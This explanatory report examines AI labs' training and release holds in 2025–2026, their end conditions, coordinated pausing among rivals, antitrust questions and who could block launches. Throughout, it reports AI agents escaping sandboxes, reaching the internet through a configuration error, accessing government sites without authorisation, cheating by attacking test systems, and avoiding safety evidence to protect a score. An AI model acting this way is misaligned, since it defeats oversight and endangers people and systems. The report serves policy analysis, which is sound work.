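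A follow-up test on 50 selected scenarios gives clearer evidence about the effect of penalizing models for looking. All four models looked every time when looking carried no penalty and created no duty to act. A 60-point penalty reduced this to 18% for o3, 32% for Sonnet, 33% for GPT-5.5 and 72% for Opus. When there was no penalty but any problem found would have to be fixed, which might delay or cancel the project, o3 looked only 40% of the time. Its rate rose to 86% when the duty remained but the scenario no longer mentioned delay or cancellation. o3 seems to have been avoiding a threat to its score more than the duty itself.

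Once they had looked, the models halted in 88% to 100% of the cases where they should have. But an AI grader judged more than 90% of GPT-5.5's and o3's partial repairs too vague or generic to address the problem, though human graders agreed with it only moderately. A developer that accepted such a repair as a conditional go would have nothing definite to check.

The experiment comes from a single-author preprint. Each scenario told the model that evidence was available and what it would cost, whereas a model at work might have to notice by itself that something was missing, which is probably harder. The most severe problem also involved discrimination against a protected group, so the models may have reacted to the kind of harm as well as its severity. The results still suggest an easy precaution, which is to show the safety report to whoever decides, human or AI, before they can approve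 a launch.

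## How a hold is called, and what ends it

A hold reduces risk only if people use the time to find or fix a problem and restart because that work is finished. Between July 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta held back training runs, internal uses and public releases, often after something had gone wrong. In nearly every case, the company that called the hold also decided when to end it. Few holds had an end condition that anyone outside the company could have tested.

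### Who stops the work

The fastest holds start with an alarm. Under monitoring rules that OpenAI published in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The burden of proof is therefore on the people who want to continue, as it should have been before the Challenger launch.

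Nolan calls this pause automatic, but OpenAI's wording leaves the decision to staff, who may be reluctant to stop an expensive run in the middle of the night. Anthropic's equivalent tool leaves less to staff because it blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human.

An alarm normally stops one task or run, while stopping a whole class of work takes a decision by the company's leaders or a government. The US government made such a decision in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 soon after its release. The suspension lasted 18 days.

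Fable 5 is Claude Mythos 5 with safeguards added. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5 without them posed too great a cyber risk for public release. The government seems to have worried that users could get around the safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if this was easy, Fable could pose a foreseeable risk to national security. The week before the release, President Trump had signed an order asking developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Fable came out too soon after the order for a 30-day review.

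Anthropic couldn't end this hold on its own judgment. But the department doesn't appear to have published what Anthropic had to show, so outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed a weakness or officials changed their minds about the risk.

### The holds side by side

| Hold | Trigger | Gate closed | What continued | Stated end condition | Who confirmed it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
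| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Doubts about a release nobody could undo | General release | OpenAI's hosted models | More safety tests and a review of high-risk areas | OpenAI | About 25 days |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Worry that users could bypass its safeguards | General release | Models outside the government's order | None published | Commerce Department | 18 days |
| OpenAI's latest models, summer 2026 | Hugging Face incident | Large RL runs | Other research and customer products | Safer training environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI | Two weeks |
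| OpenAI's largest planned RL run, summer 2026 | The same incident and Astra's cyber abilities | Large RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | New security requirements and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI | Until August 28; start date unclear |
| Anthropic's unreleased models, summer 2026 | Two incidents disclosed in late July | Large RL runs | Not reported | Not reported | Anthropic | Several weeks |
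| Meta's Muse model, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Release | Not reported | Not reported | Meta, apparently | Not reported |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | A research model reached the internet | Large RL runs and internal use | Security testing | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Alignment tests fell short | General release | The earlier Astra | None published | Nobody yet | Open-ended |
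| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No incident; a higher standard | Start of pretraining | Sales of existing models | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | Anthropic | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, autumn 2026 | Misuse classifiers below standard | General release | Sales of existing models | Better classifiers | Anthropic | Open-ended |
| One Anthropic frontier model, 2026 | Unfinished testing and monitoring | Full internal deployment | Limited internal use | More testing and stronger controls | Anthropic | Not reported |
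| Anthropic's waiting period, from November 2026 | Each new model that advances the frontier | Use to build a successor | Alignment, security and safety work | 14 days pass | Anthropic | 14 days |

The Muse delay is of little use as evidence because, without an end condition or a length, nobody can say what it achieved. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay in September 2026 while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down.

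The open-weight model is a better example, although Altman gave no new date when he postponed it. OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss on August 5, 2025, together with a study of how dangerous it could become if misused. For the study, OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still fell short of the "High" level in the company's framework. Anyone who downloaded the weights could attempt the same retraining, so this was the right thing to test, and a bad result could have stopped the release. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had made the test a launch condition beforehand.

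Anthropic disclosed its RL pause only at the end of August 2026. In one of the incidents that led to the pause, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic then blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the two companies' pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

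### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case whether work could resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while staff strengthened the training environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended monitoring.

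Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. Some of the work that did stop was held for longer than two weeks. On August 18, OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work due to move first. On September 1, it was still holding back some small experimental runs.

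OpenAI held its largest planned RL run because it wanted the new security requirements in place and more evidence that its models were aligned. A security engineer can check most of the requirements, for instance by confirming that a machine running untrusted code has no route to the internet. "More evidence" is harder to check because OpenAI didn't say how much would be enough. When OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, its only explanation was that the new safety and security requirements were in place.

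Twenty-three days later, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Press Trust of India's September account of OpenAI's disclosure dates the incident to September 20. OpenAI's post, quoted by The Tribune, says that training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause also started on September 20. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, which is probably a typo for September 20.

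Reports also differ on the cause. Beaumont says the pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI made the two disclosures within days of each other, so both may have contributed to the decision.

This time OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and much of their internal use. It said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Because this condition depends on the company's own confidence, outsiders can't test whether it has been met, and no one can show that staff restarted training too early.

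The work done during the pause was much better than the condition. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services. Some of these weaknesses let agents escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. Agents also found ways to communicate between environments that should have been isolated. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and reported the software flaws to the maintainers, including those of a widely used data-compression tool.

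These findings also weaken the case for the August restart. OpenAI had already strengthened its environments and resumed its largest run before a later round of attacks revealed ways out of them. The August requirements were probably an improvement, but meeting them didn't show that the environments were secure.

OpenAI reported one reassuring result, that it hadn't found a route to the internet "agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This statement would still be true if a route took an agent a day of work to exploit, or if an easy route set off an alarm. To use this as a condition for restarting, OpenAI would need to say how much effort counts as trivial and how quickly somebody must stop the agent after an alarm.

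Compliance with the ban on live internet access in frontier training is easier to judge, because a training machine either has a working connection or doesn't. The ban also depends less on the model's good behaviour, although the red-teaming showed that a closed network may still have a way out.

OpenAI published this account on October 23, 22 days after it restarted. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research had published the results of their pilot review the day before. The repairs were unverified, so the review wasn't outside approval of the restart, and only OpenAI confirmed that its condition was met.

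### GPT-6.1 Astra

While training was paused, OpenAI also held back a finished model. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on September 28 that it wouldn't. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

Customers want an agent that keeps going when a program crashes or a file is missing. But an agent that treats every refusal as another obstacle may look for a way around the rules. Reducing persistence overall would make the product worse, so developers need tests that distinguish useful persistence from dangerous persistence.

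OpenAI had already published results four weeks earlier from simulations of very hard or impossible cyber tasks, in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while the first Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around the block.

These tests suggest a simple launch condition: a new version must respect limits at least as reliably as the one it replaces. OpenAI may have applied a condition like this to GPT-6.1, but Jain's public statement mentions only a "bar" that the model didn't meet. The statement doesn't specify which test the model failed, by how much, or what would let it launch.

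If OpenAI retrains the model, it should also use new tests. A model trained repeatedly against the same simulations may learn to recognise them and still overstep its limits elsewhere. Any hold that ends when a model passes the test it failed has the same problem, because the developer has a strong incentive to train for that test.

Still, the decision must have been inconvenient. The company gave up a release that was only weeks away, and did so the day before its annual developer conference. The reason was the model's behaviour, whereas many earlier worries had been about what customers might do with a model.

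### Anthropic's measures of November 30

Anthropic's announcement covered four gates. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage on pretraining. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January after deciding that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. Amodei wrote that the delay was not a response to an incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred.

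A hold called before work begins is unusual. OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's summer pause came after models had done something unauthorised. An earlier hold is usually safer and takes less work, because there is no half-trained model to protect and no damage to investigate.

Anthropic used the time to move staff to safety work and set up computing systems that should make the weights harder to steal, according to Scripps News. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But the condition for starting is that Anthropic is satisfied with its progress. The number of fixes doesn't help an outsider predict when that will be, since nobody has said how many issues remain or how serious the fixed ones were.

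The hold on general releases has a clearer purpose, to improve the misuse filters. The company could make this a testable condition by publishing the share of attacks the filters must stop and having outside testers measure how many they do stop, but it hasn't published such a figure. The limit on one model's internal deployment is even vaguer.

The 14-day wait is the only one of the four with an exact end. It starts after Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anyone with access to the internal records could check whether Anthropic had kept the model out of capabilities research during those 14 days.

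However, the only condition for ending the wait is that 14 days have passed. If tests on day 12 showed that the model was sabotaging code, the announced rule wouldn't extend the wait, though Anthropic presumably would. The company also decides which models advance the frontier. Tech Trenches complains that nobody has promised to log which jobs used the new model, or to publish the log. An embedded evaluator could do this fairly easily, and it would make the trial much more informative.

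These measures go beyond what Anthropic has promised to do. According to The Next Web, in February 2026 the company dropped its 2023 pledge never to train a model without adequate safety measures already in place, and it now commits only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. A company deserves some credit for stopping when its rules don't require it, but it can end a voluntary hold whenever it likes without breaking a promise.

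Amodei makes a larger conditional promise in the same essay. He believes people can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that he doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out that AI can't be built safely, or why it would then stop. The objection is strong, because a promise to stop needs a trigger that a security team or a board can watch for, and a change of belief isn't one.

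### Launches that didn't wait

Developers have also kept to a launch date when their testers needed more time. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o, released that May, into one week. Employees told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

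The Wall Street Journal later reported that a fuller analysis found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. No disaster followed, but the tests were supposed to inform the release decision, and this analysis was finished after users already had the model.

Testing time seems to have become shorter still. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's newest models had only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Better automated tests can replace some of that time, but probably not the time a skilled tester needs to get to know a model and try something unusual.

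In these launches, the date was fixed and the tests had to fit around it. A hold reverses this if the company sets the date based on the test results. Announcing a hold of "six weeks" can undermine this, because staff then know when the company expects to restart, and as that date approaches, the remaining work may look more like something they can finish later.

### What the holds cost and found

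Critics say that the holds were short, that the companies judged themselves, and that the announcements were good publicity. The evidence differs for each complaint.

The evidence on how long a hold should last is mixed. OpenAI's agents found several serious weaknesses in eleven days, so a short hold can be useful if the work is intense and well aimed. But the summer hold ended before OpenAI had found ways out of its research environments that its own agents could discover a few weeks later. Whether Anthropic's six weeks is long enough depends on what the security work requires, which the public doesn't know.

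Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, so a six-week delay might now set it back as much as twelve weeks would have a year earlier. Anthropic has lost much less than that, though, because it can keep improving and selling models it has already trained.

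Its other downsides are easier to see. About 150 product engineers moved to security work starting in April 2026. Nolan reports that Anthropic more recently moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely from the teams that build and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Amodei has written that holding Mythos back from February to June probably lost the company a significant part of its several-month lead. OpenAI says that its summer changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't say how long the delays were.

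The complaint about self-judgement is largely correct. No outsider had to approve any of the restarts in the table that a company called for itself, although the Commerce Department ended the Fable suspension. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asks whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and be spending its computing power on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Nobody can rule this out from public information.

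The disclosure in Anthropic's prospectus makes a wholly invented delay unlikely. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, points to the staff transfers, which are harder to fake than a date because hundreds of employees would know if they hadn't happened. Embedded evaluators could resolve much of the remaining doubt by comparing the company's earlier training schedule with its computing records.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, because they could have read about it in the prospectus five weeks earlier and because, according to Tech Trenches, an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

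The hold could be worthwhile even if the announcement helped the share price. A company that gains customers or investors by stopping for a good reason will be more willing to stop again. But a company that announces a hold and does very little can get the same reward. OpenAI's September findings are therefore more persuasive than Anthropic's figure of 18,000 fixes, which could include thousands of trivial ones. OpenAI described failures of the same kind as those that had led to the hold.

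### What a good hold specifies

A company can set out the terms of a hold in a few lines on the day it begins. OpenAI might have announced its September pause like this, with invented numbers:

- RL training and internal use with tools stop for every model at or above a named level of capability. Security tests may continue in a separate, sealed environment.
- Work restarts when training machines have no route to the live internet, monitoring covers every run, and attackers have made 300 attempts to escape since the last repair without one succeeding undetected.
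- A security team that doesn't report to the head of research signs the confirmation, and an outside evaluator repeats a sample of the tests.
- If the hold lasts more than 14 days, the company publishes which conditions are still unmet.
- Anyone who restarts a run earlier records a waiver, with a name and a reason.

The attempts have to come after the last repair because a repair can fail or open another route. The number also needs some thought. If 1% of attempts could succeed undetected, and they were independent, the chance of seeing no such success in 300 would be

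0.99^300 ≈ 0.05.

A clean result would therefore be fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. A rate just under 1% might still be far too high for a training run in which agents could make thousands of attempts, so a larger run needs a stricter test. Copies of one model may also overlook the same route, so 300 of their attempts are weaker evidence than 300 independent ones. The company should include human attackers in the test and, if it can do so safely, more than one model.

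A minimum length can also be useful, especially when outside partners need time to examine a model. Anthropic could keep its 14-day wait and add that it continues until the model has passed a named set of tests. If a condition turns out to be impossible or badly chosen, the company could change it at the review date, but would have to do so openly and explain why before the restart.

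## Conditional pauses and common rules among rival developers

A developer has more to lose from pausing when its rivals keep working. Its customers may leave, and the danger it was trying to avoid may arrive anyway in a competitor's model. A company may therefore refuse to pause alone even if it would gladly do so alongside its rivals.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two companies are about to launch models with the same unsolved safety problem. Each must decide whether to hold or launch without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the company making the choice, including its share of the harm from any disaster.

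| | Rival holds | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds | 4 | 0 |
| Company launches | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best if both hold. But a company that holds alone loses customers and still faces the danger from its rival's model. If the rival holds with probability p, holding is worth 4p on average and launching is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding is better only if 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3. A company may therefore launch purely because it doesn't trust its rival to hold. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt.

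Now suppose launching alone is worth 5, perhaps because the first company to launch would win most customers. Launching is then worth 2 + 3p, and holding would be better only if p were above 2, which is impossible. In this prisoner's dilemma, each company launches regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4 by both holding.

In both games, a verified promise of "I hold if you hold" leaves the rival to choose between both companies holding, which is worth 4 to it, and both launching, which is worth 2, so it holds. In the stag hunt, the company that made the promise has no reason to break it, because launching alone would lower its payoff from 4 to 3. Each side only needs good evidence that the other is holding. In the prisoner's dilemma, breaking the promise would raise the company's payoff from 4 to 5, so there must also be a penalty greater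 than 1 for breaking it.

Quick detection can serve as the penalty. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly during a 90-day hold, and the rival launches as soon as it discovers the cheating. If discovery takes a fraction t of the hold, the cheater gets 5t + 2(1 − t), which is more than 4 only if t is above 2/3. Cheating therefore leaves the cheater no better off if the rival finds out within 60 days, and an embedded evaluator would probably notice a large training run much sooner. Detection wouldn't undo the harm from published weights, though.

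If two rival developers each promise only to pause if the other pauses, both can launch without breaking their promises. To prevent this, one of them has to pause first, or they need a common start date for the pause that someone else can announce.

Each additional rival makes holding harder to justify. If a single rival's launch is enough to remove the benefit of holding, and each of three rivals independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 73%. With a fourth rival it falls to 66%, just under the two-thirds needed to justify holding in the stag hunt.

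Much of the argument about slowing down is about which of these games the companies are playing. Executives should put a low value on launching alone if they think an unsafe launch could be catastrophic for everyone, but they will put a high value on it if they expect any accident to be manageable and the market to be huge.

### Five steps and four versions

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI turned the conditional promise into a procedure in 2023:

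1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and any similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The first developer secures the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under outside supervision.
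5. Work resumes when the models reach a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, OpenAI's warning in August 2026 that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities could have stopped work at Anthropic and Google too. Anthropic said at the time that its own models needed no pause. The scheme doesn't set the danger threshold or define a "similar" model, and rivals would probably argue most about these points.

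They describe four ways to make developers take part:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who decides when they resume | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer | One developer that carries on may be enough to cause severe harm |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The developers together | A company can pay the penalty and carry on; the contract may break antitrust law |
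| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one outside auditor | The auditor | Companies must trust the auditor with decisions that could cost them billions |
| Legal requirement | A law, with fines | A regulator, advised by the auditor | A legislature has to pass the law |

Alaga and Schuett rank the voluntary version last and find the mutual auditor particularly promising, because it would be fairly effective and developers might accept it. The auditor could also tell all developers when to pause, so no company would have to pause first.

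Conditional pauses still pose several practical problems. A company that has fallen behind might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, and might try to trigger one if it can choose its own auditor. Companies whose models passed will want to resume before the company whose model failed. The tests can also be dangerous, since testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. The Hugging Face incident, for example, began during a cybersecurity evaluation.

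In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This result means less than it seems to, because the experts didn't have to agree on which capabilities were dangerous enough to require a pause, or give up any revenue.

### Promises that already depend on rivals

The "assist" clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to stop competing with a rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence and help it instead, but only if the rival is careful and shares OpenAI's values. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Honoring the clause would end the most dangerous part of a race, but OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough, and few companies are likely to conclude that about a competitor that is beating them.

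The 2025 Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous capability protects people less once anyone can get it elsewhere. However, if every developer had this clause, one careless release could lead the others to lower their standards, and each could say that it had added little to the overall risk.

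In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2023 pledge with a policy under which it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their chance to do safety research on the best models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping alone, which is the outcome worth 0 in the game above, wouldn't help anyone.

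Chris Painter, of the evaluator METR, worried that without a fixed line the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Another problem is that if only a company with a significant lead has to pause, neither company in a close race would have to, even if each would do so in return for the same promise from the other. A promise to pause whenever the main rivals verifiably pause would restrain companies in that case.

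### The attempts of 2026

In 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing the development of automated AI. They weren't asking anyone to change the pace yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Developing the tools first is sensible, since companies can't verify a promise to slow down without them.

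On September 12, Amodei went further and proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states as far as they could verify them. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

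OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the direction, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. On September 29, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

Amodei's November essay proposed five principles for a law covering only frontier developers. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally, and before general release. Government or government-approved testers would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would check the companies' practices. Developers couldn't use a much more capable model to help improve its successor for about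 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. The authorities could also stop training or deployment if a model's safeguards didn't match its capabilities.

Amodei prefers such capability thresholds to limits on computing power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he gives no values for the thresholds and would leave a qualified agency to set them. Until someone does, nobody can say which current models the rule would stop.

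On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo calling for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next limit.

| Attempt | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing |
| Amodei's September proposal | Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, and OpenAI matched the promise; nobody promised to slow down by a stated amount |
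| White House accord | The signatories promised to police themselves, with no legal penalty if they don't |
| Amodei's November principles | Nothing unless Congress passes a law; Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and presents its measures as experiments |
| OpenAI's November memo | Nothing |

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan found no new laws and no real enforcement. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the November essay. In November, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers and Anthropic updated two models it already sold.

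Releases are an imperfect measure of pace, since a company may train a model months before launching it. OpenAI's cancelled October release and Anthropic's delayed pretraining were real slowdowns, but each company gave reasons related to its own models and security. No company has publicly held back a launch because a rival agreed to do the same.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, without weighing their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which compares the benefits with the harm to competition. A joint promise to slow down is risky because it resembles a limit on output. The law firm thinks companies would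 be legally safer researching safety together but setting their timetables separately.

Good intentions don't guarantee a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging cheap, unsafe work. A public offer to hold a launch if a rival does the same might be riskier than an unconditional hold, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated invitations to collude as unlawful even when the other company didn't accept.

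Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built the case almost entirely from public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver. Altman then said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and its policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Without claiming that the safety concerns are fake, the plaintiffs argue that these statements show an agreement and that the companies knew the legal risk.

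The plaintiffs' case may well fail, because executives can share an opinion about the pace of AI without agreeing to change it. The companies are still in an awkward position, because a promise clear and visible enough for rivals to rely on is also good evidence for a plaintiff.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller companies have similar worries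 about even a narrow waiver for safety standards.

Others think the companies don't need a waiver for most safety work. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also sees more room for collaboration under existing law than the debate suggests.

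Much of this reassurance is about sharing technical information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points to a 2014 government statement that companies could generally share information about cyber threats, but warns that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about capabilities, pace or release dates. Rivals could probably tell each other about a new jailbreak, but they have much less assurance that they could agree to delay their launches until someone fixed it.

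The Justice Department's business review process lets companies describe a plan and ask whether the department would challenge it. A plan for a mutual auditor would be a good one to submit. Alaga and Schuett expected that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, although they said they weren't antitrust experts. Courts can treat such contracts as a single agreement if each company signs on the understanding that its rivals will too, and a conditional pause depends on that understanding. A law requiring all frontier developers to pause would carry less antitrust risk, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

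### Who could block a launch

In June, the American government used export controls to stop two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sexton (2026) reports in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that another company had found a way around Fable's safeguards and told officials who hadn't taken part in Fable's safety evaluations. He complains that the government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently, though it had similar capabilities. Even if the warning about Fable was sincere, a government that acts on such warnings without a published procedure gives companies a way to stop their rivals' launches.

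Several proposals would replace this improvisation:

| Proposal | Who tests or evaluates | Who could block a model, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's federal framework | A stronger CAISI | Testing alone gives CAISI no power to block |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A government agency or approved private testers | The government, if deployment poses an unacceptable risk in one of four areas |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at Commerce's request, if catastrophic harm is imminent |
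| Amodei, November 2026 | A government agency or approved testers | A regulator, which could also stop training and internal use |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 | Licensed private verifiers | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order, after a report of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Third Way, August 2026 | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | Whoever Congress puts in charge of vetting, before any frontier model's release |

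OpenAI's framework would make CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring how far AI is improving itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the framework's obligations form a sequence with unstated prerequisites, although they read as a list. Congress would also have to decide what happens when CAISI finds a model too dangerous.

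Anthropic's position has changed more than once. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and said the government should be able to block a model over cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up those dangers. Anthropic's draft bill was narrower. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that a model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state laws and forbid any other agency to suspend a model. In November, Amodei wanted regulators to have power over training and internal use as well, and wanted states to be free to set stricter rules in most areas.

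The word "imminent" matters more than the number of deaths. If a model added a 1 in 250 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, many regulators would find that unacceptable, but nobody could honestly tell a judge that the attack was about to happen. A launch decision is supposed to deal with the danger before an attack is imminent.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the draft represented the proposals in the company's June framework. Charlie Bullock, of the policy organisation LawAI, finds this hard to reconcile with Amodei's essays. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he says the draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, and suggests writing the strong bill Amodei describes to see whether the company backs it. This would be a fair test,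 because Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities.

Under Anthropic's draft, a model can launch unless the government proves there is an imminent threat. Third Way's proposal for mandatory vetting differs most clearly in making the developer wait until someone has judged the model safe to release. Sexton notes that neither the FRONTIER Act nor a related draft requires anyone to make that judgement beforehand. Private verifiers would probably work faster than a government agency, but the developers would pay them. CAISI would be more independent of the industry but more exposed to political pressure, and its budget is only $15 million. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year for it, which is small compared with the cost of a long queue of delayed launches.

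### Incumbents and China

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He argues that big companies can easily afford the fixed cost of evaluators and audits, while companies that build many small custom models can't. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, argues that slowing down would create a cartel of established developers.

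Limiting the law to frontier companies partly addresses this concern, since a startup that adapts a small model wouldn't have to host evaluators. But a new company would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor, and a joint pause would also tend to keep the leading companies ahead while it lasted. Public money for testing would help with the cost but do little to change the advantage a pause gives the leaders.

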